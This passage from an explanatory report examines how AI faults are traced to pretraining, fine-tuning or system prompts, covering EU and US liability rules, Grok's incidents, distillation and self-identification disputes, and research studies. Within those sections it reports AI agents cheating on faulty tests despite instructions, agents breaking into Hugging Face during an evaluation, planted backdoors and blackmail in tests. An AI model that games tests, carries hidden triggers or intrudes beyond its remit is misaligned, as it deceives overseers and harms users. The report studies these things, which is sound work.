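The proposed access counts would be more useful for tracing a behavior if they also included how many people can edit the live prompt, the post-training data and the stored pretraining text, and how many of them can do it alone. A regulator who knows only that 200 people can use an internal model has little idea who could have changed Grok's prompt.

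## Who answers in law, and does the stage change the answer?

The person who changed a model may not be the one who has to pay for the harm it does. If an employee slips a bad line into a chatbot's prompt, the people the chatbot misleads will sue the company, not the employee. Liability is harder to assign when one company trained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third wrote the prompt. An injured person could then sue any of the three, and which one is liable may depend on the stage that produced the behavior.

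### Two views of responsibility

On one view, responsibility should follow control, so whoever ran the faulty stage answers for the result. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), make a detailed case for this under European law. They argue that a model's original developer generally can't be liable for risks that arise only from how someone else applies the model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. The party that controls a stage is usually the one that can prevent the fault. If developers of open models were liable for every bad fine-tune, they would answer for thousands of models they had never seen, and some might stop releasing weights. Fine-tuners would also have less reason to check their data.

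Hacker and Holweg propose settling disputes by running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If the original doesn't produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modifier alone is liable. If it does, the original developer is liable. If both contributed, they may be jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost.

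This is the checkpoint comparison that researchers use to find when a behavior entered the weights, and it has the same weakness. In one of the runs by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor from poisoned pretraining text worked on barely 1 percent of test prompts before post-training. Across the runs, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor far more effective. A court that compared the models before and after fine-tuning could blame a fine-tuner who had done nothing wrong.

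The opposing view is that whoever sells or runs the system should answer for the harm, whichever stage caused it. The best argument for this view is that many good claims would fail if injured people had to prove which stage was at fault. A customer sees only the chatbot's answer, while the companies hold the checkpoints, the training data and the edit history of the prompt. Nobody will repeat a large model's pretraining for one lawsuit. The seller chose the model, earns money from it, can test it before release and can agree with its suppliers in advance who will bear which losses.

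Another worry is that developers will use "it came from the data" as an excuse. Strangers wrote most pretraining text, and suing them all would be impractical. Anthropic attributed its models' blackmail in tests mainly to fiction about evil AI. If a developer successfully used the same explanation as a defense in court, nobody would be held responsible, even though the developer had selected the text and decided how much safety training to add.

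In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box, even though its software had derived them from other people's searches. The court held that Google had a duty to act once it knew of a harmful suggestion. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies to language models, which they describe as large-scale autocomplete engines.

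Holding the seller responsible can be unfair too. A small business might have to pay for harm caused by a backdoor that it had no realistic way of finding. It could try to recover the money from the model's developer, but only if the contract allows it and the developer can pay.

The two views conflict less if the law decides who compensates the victim separately from who finally bears the cost. Hacker and Holweg propose this for discrimination. If the original model has the same bias as the modified one, they would let the victim claim from the developer, the modifier or the business using the model. The modifier and the business could then recover the full amount from the developer. Only the companies, not the victim, would need to know where the bias came from.

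### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act assigns duties partly by stage. The provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties don't apply to open-source models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too.

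For a single developer, the stage makes no difference. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run through all the developer's later changes, so a developer can't avoid its duties by showing that a fault arose in midtraining or preference training.

A second company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes:

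compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

Few fine-tuners will come close to using a third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times tokens, so for a given model, a third of the compute means about a third of the tokens. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 5.8 trillion tokens before post-training, so a modifier would need more than 1.9 trillion. Olmo 3's own supervised fine-tuning used less than 1 percent of the 5.8 trillion.

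If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Olmo 3 took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. For a model of that size whose developer disclosed nothing, the threshold would be about a tenth of what it would be if the modifier knew the true figure. The modifier could therefore take on duties it would not have had if the developer had disclosed the compute.

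A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification and its training data, so each company answers for its own stage. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk, because the Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do.

It is sometimes unclear who modified a model. For example, some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the weights. The Commission would decide these cases individually and says control of the weights may be an important factor.

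Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to harm. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, with far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) also objects that such thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that a developer can stop training just below them. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third test and add "consequence scanning", a structured check of who could get hurt and how. Under their proposal, fine-tuning on data with a serious known bias would make a company a provider however little compute it used. A new system prompt usually would not, unless it created a major risk, for example by telling the model to produce hate speech.

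Another option is to measure the change in behavior directly. A report by the JRC, the Commission's research centre, discusses comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models, but notes that it is hard to decide how much change makes a model new. Measuring behavior would fit the purpose of the rule better than counting operations, but small companies would have to do much more testing.

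Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes new deadlines and several other changes, but none to the one-third test. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The 10²⁵ figure may change, since experts and governments have urged the Commission to update it. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to doing so as of April.

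The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. They also don't apply to liability law. A fine-tuner far below the threshold has no duties as a model provider but may still have to compensate someone its model injures.

### When the purpose matters more than the training

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and under these rules a company can become a provider without doing any model training. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the model a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk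 system because it changed the system's purpose, even though it left the weights as they were.

Other cases are less clear. If a company gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to compare candidates, the company may or may not have changed the assistant's purpose. CERRE also considers an agent that starts doing high-risk work without anyone having deployed it for that purpose. The rule on changed purposes is not well suited to this case, because it assigns responsibility to the company that decided on the change, and no company made that decision.

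Faults can also arise between systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's software uses that estimate to set its alarms after surgery. The first vendor updates its model, the risk scores shift, and the alarms become less reliable although the second system hasn't changed. Asking which training stage was at fault would not help much here, because the update improved the first vendor's product and the second vendor's product worked with the scores it was tested on.

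How developers describe a system can affect their legal duties. If they present it as broadly applicable and don't exclude high-risk uses, it counts as intended for those uses too, under draft guidance summarized by Mayer Brown. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI safety components in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

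### Intended bias in US government contracts

In the United States, a rule for government purchases depends on the developer's intention. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order on ideological bias in language models bought by federal agencies. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. That December, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, sent agencies a memo on how to apply the order (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

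Vought does not define "intentionally encode". The words seem to cover every stage, since a developer could deliberately build in a political lean by choosing the pretraining text, picking the preference pairs or writing a line in the prompt. A lean that came from web text without anyone intending it would not break this rule, so "it came from the data" could be a real defense here.

That defense would be incomplete. The order also requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts, whatever the developer intended. A vendor whose model gives false answers about history can't meet that requirement by showing that the errors came from web text.

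Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model, system or data. Asking for system prompts is optional, and an agency may do so if it decides it needs more information, as it might for a public chatbot. Vought lists system prompts under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", although they belong to neither stage. If the vendor is a reseller, the agency can also ask what prompts, filters or fine-tuning the reseller added, to help separate those changes from the developer's. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights when they can.

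According to PolicyRisk, the order also allows vendors to meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing ideological judgments through the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Disclosure is easier for a prompt than for training. Anyone can read an instruction to ignore certain sources, whereas a preference dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of answers whose combined effect is hard to see.

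The line about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt of February 2025 shows how hard the order could be to apply. The order came later and would have applied only to a federal purchase, but such an instruction looks like a deliberate political judgment. Users could read the prompt, though, so the exception for visible judgments might protect the line. And if an employee added it without permission, as xAI said, it is unclear whether the *developer* intended anything.

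An agency that finds a violation can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct it, and PolicyRisk reports that the vendor may then have to pay for removing the model. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source license, though agencies should still check them before use.

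### Liability for defective products

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, liability depends much less on who did what. The directive covers software, including AI, and an injured person has to prove only that a defective product caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later update or substantial modification brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

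The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Claims for defamation and most other harms from chatbots fall under national law, which usually requires the injured person to prove fault. The Commission proposed another directive to help with such claims but withdrew it.

Several companies can be liable for the same damage, including the manufacturers of the finished product and of a defective component. Hacker and Holweg add that the directive shifts much of the burden of proof to the defendant in machine-learning cases. A person who can't tell whether the base model or the fine-tuning was at fault may therefore still be able to win, which answers the main argument for holding the seller responsible.

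The stage matters again when someone modifies a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. It can escape liability if the defect is in a part that its modification didn't affect.

A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the official text on EUR-Lex sets two conditions. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

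It is uncertain which definition applies to a fine-tuned model. Hacker and Holweg argue for the AI Act's definition, so that anyone who becomes a new provider also becomes a new manufacturer. But the Commission's one-third test comes from guidelines that expressly exclude liability. A small fine-tuning run that makes a model dangerous would fail that test and could easily meet both of the directive's conditions. Those conditions seem the better guide for compensation, since a small training run can lead to as serious an injury to a patient as a large one.

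Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the product went on sale. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* lists the exceptions, which are defects caused by a substantial modification, an update or a missing update within the manufacturer's control. A company that runs its own chatbot controls both the weights and the prompt, so it gains little by showing that it added a bad prompt months after launch.

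### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore applies equally to a model's developer, a company that fine-tuned it and a business that only wrote a prompt.

AB 316 doesn't make any defendant automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. Although a fine-tuner can't argue in its defense that the model acted on its own, it can argue that the developer trained the model badly. Evidence about which stage produced the behavior therefore still helps divide the blame.

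On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), the state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Because that claim concerns what OpenAI should have anticipated and prevented, the state could succeed without showing whether the agents' behavior came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. Evidence that OpenAI had seen similar behavior in training would still help the state. The court has not yet decided the case.

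### What incident reports have to explain

Reports to regulators could help establish what went wrong, but neither California's nor New York's reporting law requires developers to name a cause or a stage. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and also requires the date, the reasons and a short description.

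The EU requires more from providers of models with systemic risk, who must document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The code of practice that providers can sign to show compliance also calls for a root cause analysis that covers the inputs and any safeguards that failed, but it does not require providers to assign the fault to a training stage.

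Leaving the stage out of a first report is sensible. OpenAI needed months to trace the source of the goblins, and its first account of the flattering GPT-4o was much less detailed than its second. A developer with 72 hours to name a stage would often guess, and that guess might then affect a lawsuit. It would be better to name the stage in a follow-up report. Until then, the developer should keep its checkpoints, data and prompt history.

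### A hospital fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a hospital in the EU downloads an open chat model and fine-tunes it on its own patient leaflets. It adds a system prompt and launches the result in 2027 as an assistant for patients at home. A patient who takes a blood thinner asks what to use for back pain. The assistant recommends ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with some blood thinners, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

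An expert puts 200 similar questions to three versions of the model and counts the dangerous answers. These invented results show what the expert might find:

| Source of the flaw | Original model, neutral prompt | Fine-tuned model, neutral prompt | Fine-tuned model, hospital's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 30 | 31 | 30 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Hospital's prompt | 1 | 2 | 30 |
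| Original model and fine-tuning | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The hospital is very unlikely to count as the provider of a general-purpose model, because fine-tuning on leaflets takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. It may count as the provider of a high-risk system, since it gave a general model a medical purpose, but those duties would not yet apply in 2027. The patient's claim would rest mainly on product liability and national law.

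**If the flaw came from the original model**, Hacker and Holweg's test points to the developer. Under the directive, the patient might claim against the developer as manufacturer of a defective component and against the hospital as manufacturer of the finished assistant. The hospital could reply that it made the assistant for its own use, but IBF Solutions expects in-house manufacture to matter under the directive's definition of a manufacturer.

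The hospital would do better to argue that it only modified someone else's product and that the defect lies in a part it didn't change. That argument works for a garage that replaced the brakes on a car with a faulty engine. It is harder to apply to a language model, because ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network. The hospital's case would be stronger if it had trained a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged. The new directive does not apply until after December 9, so no court has yet decided under it what counts as an unaffected part of a neural network.

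The developer might instead avoid liability, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This exemption might protect a university or a nonprofit laboratory. The patient would then have to seek compensation from the hospital, even though the flaw came from the developer. If the developer released the model before December 2026, the older rules might apply, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software.

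**If the flaw came from the fine-tuning**, the hospital is the natural defendant on both views. Its leaflets may have been out of date. But the original model might have given safe answers only because of a safeguard that disappears under almost any further training, as circuit breaking did in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. By the comparison, the hospital would then be at fault for removing something it didn't know was fragile. Hacker and Holweg argue for protecting the developer on the assumption that it gave adequate instructions, so a lot would depend on whether it had warned people who fine-tune the model. Courts have not settled how specific such a warning must be.

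**If the flaw came from the prompt**, the hospital might have written "Give a direct answer and do not refer patients to a doctor" to reduce phone calls. Hacker and Holweg don't usually count a prompt as a substantial modification, so the prompt alone might not make the hospital a manufacturer. The patient could still sue the hospital for carelessness but would normally have to prove fault. But this hospital also fine-tuned the model and built the assistant, which gives the patient other grounds for treating it as a manufacturer. The stage may affect what the patient has to prove more than whom the patient can sue.

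Liability is hardest to divide in the last row of the table. Fine-tuning tripled the number of dangerous answers, but the original model already gave some. The patient could claim the whole amount from the hospital, which could then seek a share from the developer. A court might use the counts of dangerous answers to set the shares, but it could give more weight to who should have noticed the problem.

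Suppose the developer had published corrected weights a month before the injury and the hospital had not installed them. If the hospital had used the model through the developer's online service, the developer could have replaced the weights itself, so a missing fix would have been within its control. But it can't replace weights on the hospital's own computers. No court has decided whether the directive requires the developer only to publish the correction in that case, or also to tell known users that the old version was dangerous.

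## When a mistaken attribution leads to the wrong fix or the wrong threat assessment

Lawmakers, users and researchers often form a view within days about whether a behavior comes from pretraining, post-training or the system prompt, sometimes from the model's answers alone, and then act on it. If they are wrong, they may demand a fix that doesn't help, or treat the model as more or less dangerous than it is.

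### Lawmakers and Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People offered several explanations that week. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a change xAI had made to Grok's published prompt the previous weekend, which told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests a fault in its training.

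xAI's own explanation came late on July 11. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update to an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI's staff then ran ablations on the instructions and named three lines as the main culprits:

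- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI said these lines had led Grok to put engagement above its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings it found in a thread, including hate speech.

If xAI ran the ablations properly, they are good evidence that these lines caused the replies in that model. xAI responded by removing the outdated code. But it gave no rates in its statement, so an outsider can't tell how often Grok produced such replies without the lines, or whether one line alone was enough to cause them.

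The ablations also don't explain why these lines led Grok to praise Hitler. Another model with the same lines might just have become rude or copied users' slang. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users. An instruction to match users' tone doesn't easily explain that, but the training data might. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. In June, Musk had also asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training, and many of the replies were false, including one that claimed secondhand smoke isn't real. It is not clear whether any of those replies had reached Grok's training data by July.

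Running the three lines on other companies' models would help to show how much Grok's training contributed.

On July 21, fourteen senators and two members of the House of Representatives wrote to Musk in a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025). They first asked how xAI prevents its models from promoting hate speech, including whether it keeps antisemitic content out of its training sets. They also asked how xAI tests updates before release, and which checks on prompts it had introduced after the unauthorized edit in May. If they had asked only the first question, xAI could have described its data filters without discussing the release process that had failed.

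The lawmakers made a less obvious mistake about the date. They asked whether xAI had followed a different process for its July 4 update, and whether tests before that update had shown signs of antisemitism. By xAI's account, the harmful change came on July 7, so the company could have answered both questions truthfully without mentioning it. A better question would have been whether xAI tests the complete system, with every instruction it will receive, after each change, because a change to the code around a model might not go through the model's safety tests.

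It was fair to ask about both the training data and the prompt. The outdated instructions explain why the posts began when they did, and the training may explain why Grok reacted so badly to them. The role of training matters because someone will probably write another careless prompt. However, a clean training set would not guarantee better behavior, since filtering toxic text has had mixed results.

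### Users and Grok's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts, and users soon noticed something odd. Willison's *Grok* (2025) describes asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports similar searches for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, but not for one about the best type of mango.

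Willison checked whether Grok's system prompt told it to follow its owner, as many users would suspect. Neither the prompt, which Grok repeated when asked, nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. His best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's view when asked for its own because it had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. When he asked who "one" should support instead of who "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of the arguments.

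A model's account of its prompt can be wrong, but xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. Willison (2025) reports that the company then added a line telling Grok to reach its own view instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The prompt apparently had no instruction to follow Musk, so a user who demanded that xAI delete one would have been asking for the wrong fix.

The same user might also have been wrong about xAI's intentions. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behavior was unintended. But neither his test nor xAI's statement rules out that training had rewarded Grok for agreeing with Musk. For someone deciding whether to trust Grok's political opinions, it hardly matters whether xAI intended the behavior, because the answers leaned toward Musk's views either way.

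xAI fixed a related fault at the same time. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. Someone who saw this might have thought that the fault of July 8 was still in the model. In fact, news of the earlier incident had become part of the text that the new model read. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, a fix that would have done nothing about a habit of praising Hitler.

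### Models that give another company's name

In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem* quotes a user who got this answer in five of eight tries. TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* took such an answer as proof that DeepSeek had trained its models on answers from another company's models. The reasoning is that some of those answers contained the name ChatGPT, and the new model learned to repeat it.

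But many models sometimes give the wrong name. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a 2026 survey, tested 190 models with short questions about their identity in eight languages, without a system prompt. About 60 percent gave another name at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1 percent of its answers. Anthropic's Claude sometimes called itself Qwen in Chinese and DeepSeek in Russian, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic copied either model.

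Ordinary web text can produce the same error. Soon after ChatGPT came out, it was almost the only AI assistant people wrote about, so a model that learned to write as an assistant was likely to call itself ChatGPT. The web now contains text about many assistants, and the most likely name depends on the language and the context. *Some models don't identify with their official name* presents both this explanation and copying, and suggests that the cause may differ between models.

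An older study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), found confusion about identity in 7 of 27 models. It also found large differences between the models' outputs, which is good evidence that none of the seven was another company's model under a new label. These differences are weaker evidence against distillation, because a model can be trained on some of another model's answers and still write quite differently.

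Whether a model keeps giving the same wrong name is a more useful clue than a single wrong name. When three versions of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100 percent of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 percent of its answers but used more than a dozen different ones, which suggests it has no settled identity. Kimi K2's pattern fits copying better, but it doesn't prove it, since web text dominated by one assistant would also produce a consistent wrong name.

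Removing names from copied answers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They dropped every answer that mentioned a model or an AI company, then fine-tuned open models on the rest. Many of these models called themselves GPT or Claude. They probably picked this up from the style of the answers, and a model can also pick up that style from web pages that people wrote with Claude's help.

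A model may have been distilled from another even if it doesn't call itself by the other model's name. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On July 17, 2026, the model called itself Claude in four of ten direct questions. On July 20, it didn't do so once in 40 tries, and the researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. They also checked for a phrase typical of Claude, a promise to be direct or honest "with you". In their honesty tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 88 percent of its answers and Kimi K3 in 11 percent. Telling Kimi K3 that it was Claude didn't change its rate. The researchers conclude that Claude's name is embedded in Kimi K3's weights, but they don't consider this proof of distillation.

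Just after these tests, on July 22, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States could sanction foreign models built through such theft (Quartz, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation was common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

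If web text caused the wrong name, the developer only collected public pages, so the name doesn't support an accusation of theft. If copied answers caused it, an investigator still has to find out how the developer got them. The developer might have used a public dataset that someone else assembled, or it might have opened thousands of fake accounts.

Account records are much better evidence of the second. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could be wrong about who ran those accounts or what they did with the answers, but its case doesn't depend on what any model calls itself. DeepSeek has denied a different claim, telling the reviewers of its R1 paper that the model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's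 models. It has not published the training data that would let others check this, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

### Researchers who mistake a data quirk for a trait

An odd answer can look like a flaw in a model's character. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a parent told Claude Opus 4.5 about accidentally locking their son in his room while his friend cried. The model called this an "amusing little riddle" and solved it. Murray and colleagues suspect that some feature of the message resembled the puzzles in the model's training data, though they can't check this in a closed model. They think this is more likely than indifference to children in distress, which a researcher might infer from the answer.

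Researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction training examples, with headings such as "Context:", without changing the content. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter and its performance dropped by 14 percent, while a Qwen model's results on the same questions hardly changed. Someone who tested Tülu 3 in that format would have underestimated how well it reasons, and might have tried to fix the apparent weakness with more training in logic. But the drop came from the data-extraction examples, which had taught the model to answer prompts in that format briefly.

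Varying the wording is an easy way to catch this mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" all 20 times but never to "2+5=7?", so it could evidently do the sum.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a failure because its cause is trivial. A frightened parent who gets a joke instead of help is no better off if the cause was a puzzle dataset. Knowing the cause mainly changes the fix, which could be as simple as adding examples of similar messages that need a serious answer.

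### Test models that are too easy to read

Researchers often study a fault by fine-tuning it into a model. They then know its origin, but a natural fault may look different. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 such models. Some had learned false facts and others had become misaligned after training on bad advice.

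Researchers fed 10,000 unrelated web texts to each fine-tuned model and to its original version, and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. They then added an amplified version of that difference to the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests. This made it write text much like its fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke, a model trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks.

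An AI agent that had this information and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the test models. An agent without it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. But Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace of ordinary chat training. They think the traces come from overfitting to data about a single subject. Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces, but in some models it also made the false facts harder to teach.

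Someone who tests a detection method only on narrowly trained models could be much too optimistic about finding a fault that arose by accident in a large, varied training run. For instance, the signals of political censorship that Haselhorst and colleagues found in Qwen and DeepSeek models were weaker than those from planted backdoors. Chat training and narrow fine-tuning are both post-training, so the stage of origin doesn't explain this difference, and the variety of the data matters more.

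### Cheating that depends on the company

Text that a model reads while working can also produce behavior that looks like a fixed trait. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In the first experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone.

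Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the code, 94 percent of the agents who saw this also cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated. The weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same.

A developer who saw the model only in teams might conclude that training had made it cheat habitually, and pay to retrain it. A developer who tested the model only on its own might approve it for work in teams. Both would be wrong about how it behaves in the other setting.

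Vaid's other results suggest easier fixes. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 percent to 68 percent. Rejecting cheats from the start helped only partly, because the rejected code still showed other agents how to pass. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings from honest agents arrive before any cheat is accepted.

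To find out whether the cheating was a lasting trait, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, the cheating rate on this problem was 70 percent for agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Most of the effect therefore ended with the conversation, as one would expect if the runtime context caused it.

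The record triggered the cheating, but a model's training evidently affects how easily a bad example influences it. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of record and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one kind of task, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages may be quite different in ordinary work.

### The claim about DeepSeek's code

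In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek's R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike tested 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of the system prompt. R1's code had serious vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned no customer or place, and 27.2 percent of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike's summary rounds this 43 percent relative increase to "up to 50%".

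The company ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the model's response to the words "based in Tibet" must have come from the weights. Deleting those words from the prompt might make the code safer, but that result could mislead a developer into blaming the prompt, even though the words accurately described the customer.

The size of the effect is less certain. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. By a rough calculation, an 8-point gap between two groups of that size is a little over two standard errors, and one or two of 120 comparisons would show such a rise by chance. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure. An effect across all three is harder to explain by chance, but CrowdStrike gives a rate for only the one example. An AI judge scored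 the code and was 91 percent accurate on a sample that a person checked.

VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* described DeepSeek as "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance". CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause and thinks deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggests emergent misalignment instead: training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that association may have affected its code. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer, so its code may be worse when it comes close to refusing.

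CrowdStrike also tested one of the Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and its bias was often stronger than R1's. Since Llama is an American model, the bias probably came from those answers. Running the same prompts on DeepSeek's V3, which shares a base model with R1, would help show whether R1's own post-training caused R1's bias.

A government that thought the bias was sabotage might ban DeepSeek's models and assume that others were safe. But if the bias is a side effect of training, any model could have similar weaknesses with other trigger words. For a company that just wants secure code, the advice is the same in both cases. CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding assistant in the setting where people will use it, rather than relying on public benchmarks.

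### When is it worth finding the origin first?

Suppose a developer finds a fault and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it lies in the weights. Otherwise it lies in the prompt, meaning that an edit would end it. With invented costs, a prompt edit costs 1, retraining costs 50, and leaving the fault in place costs 100. A test that reliably settles the origin costs 2. The developer has four options:

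| Option | Cost if the fault is in the prompt (70%) | Cost if it is in the weights (30%) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the prompt only | 1 | 101 | 31 |
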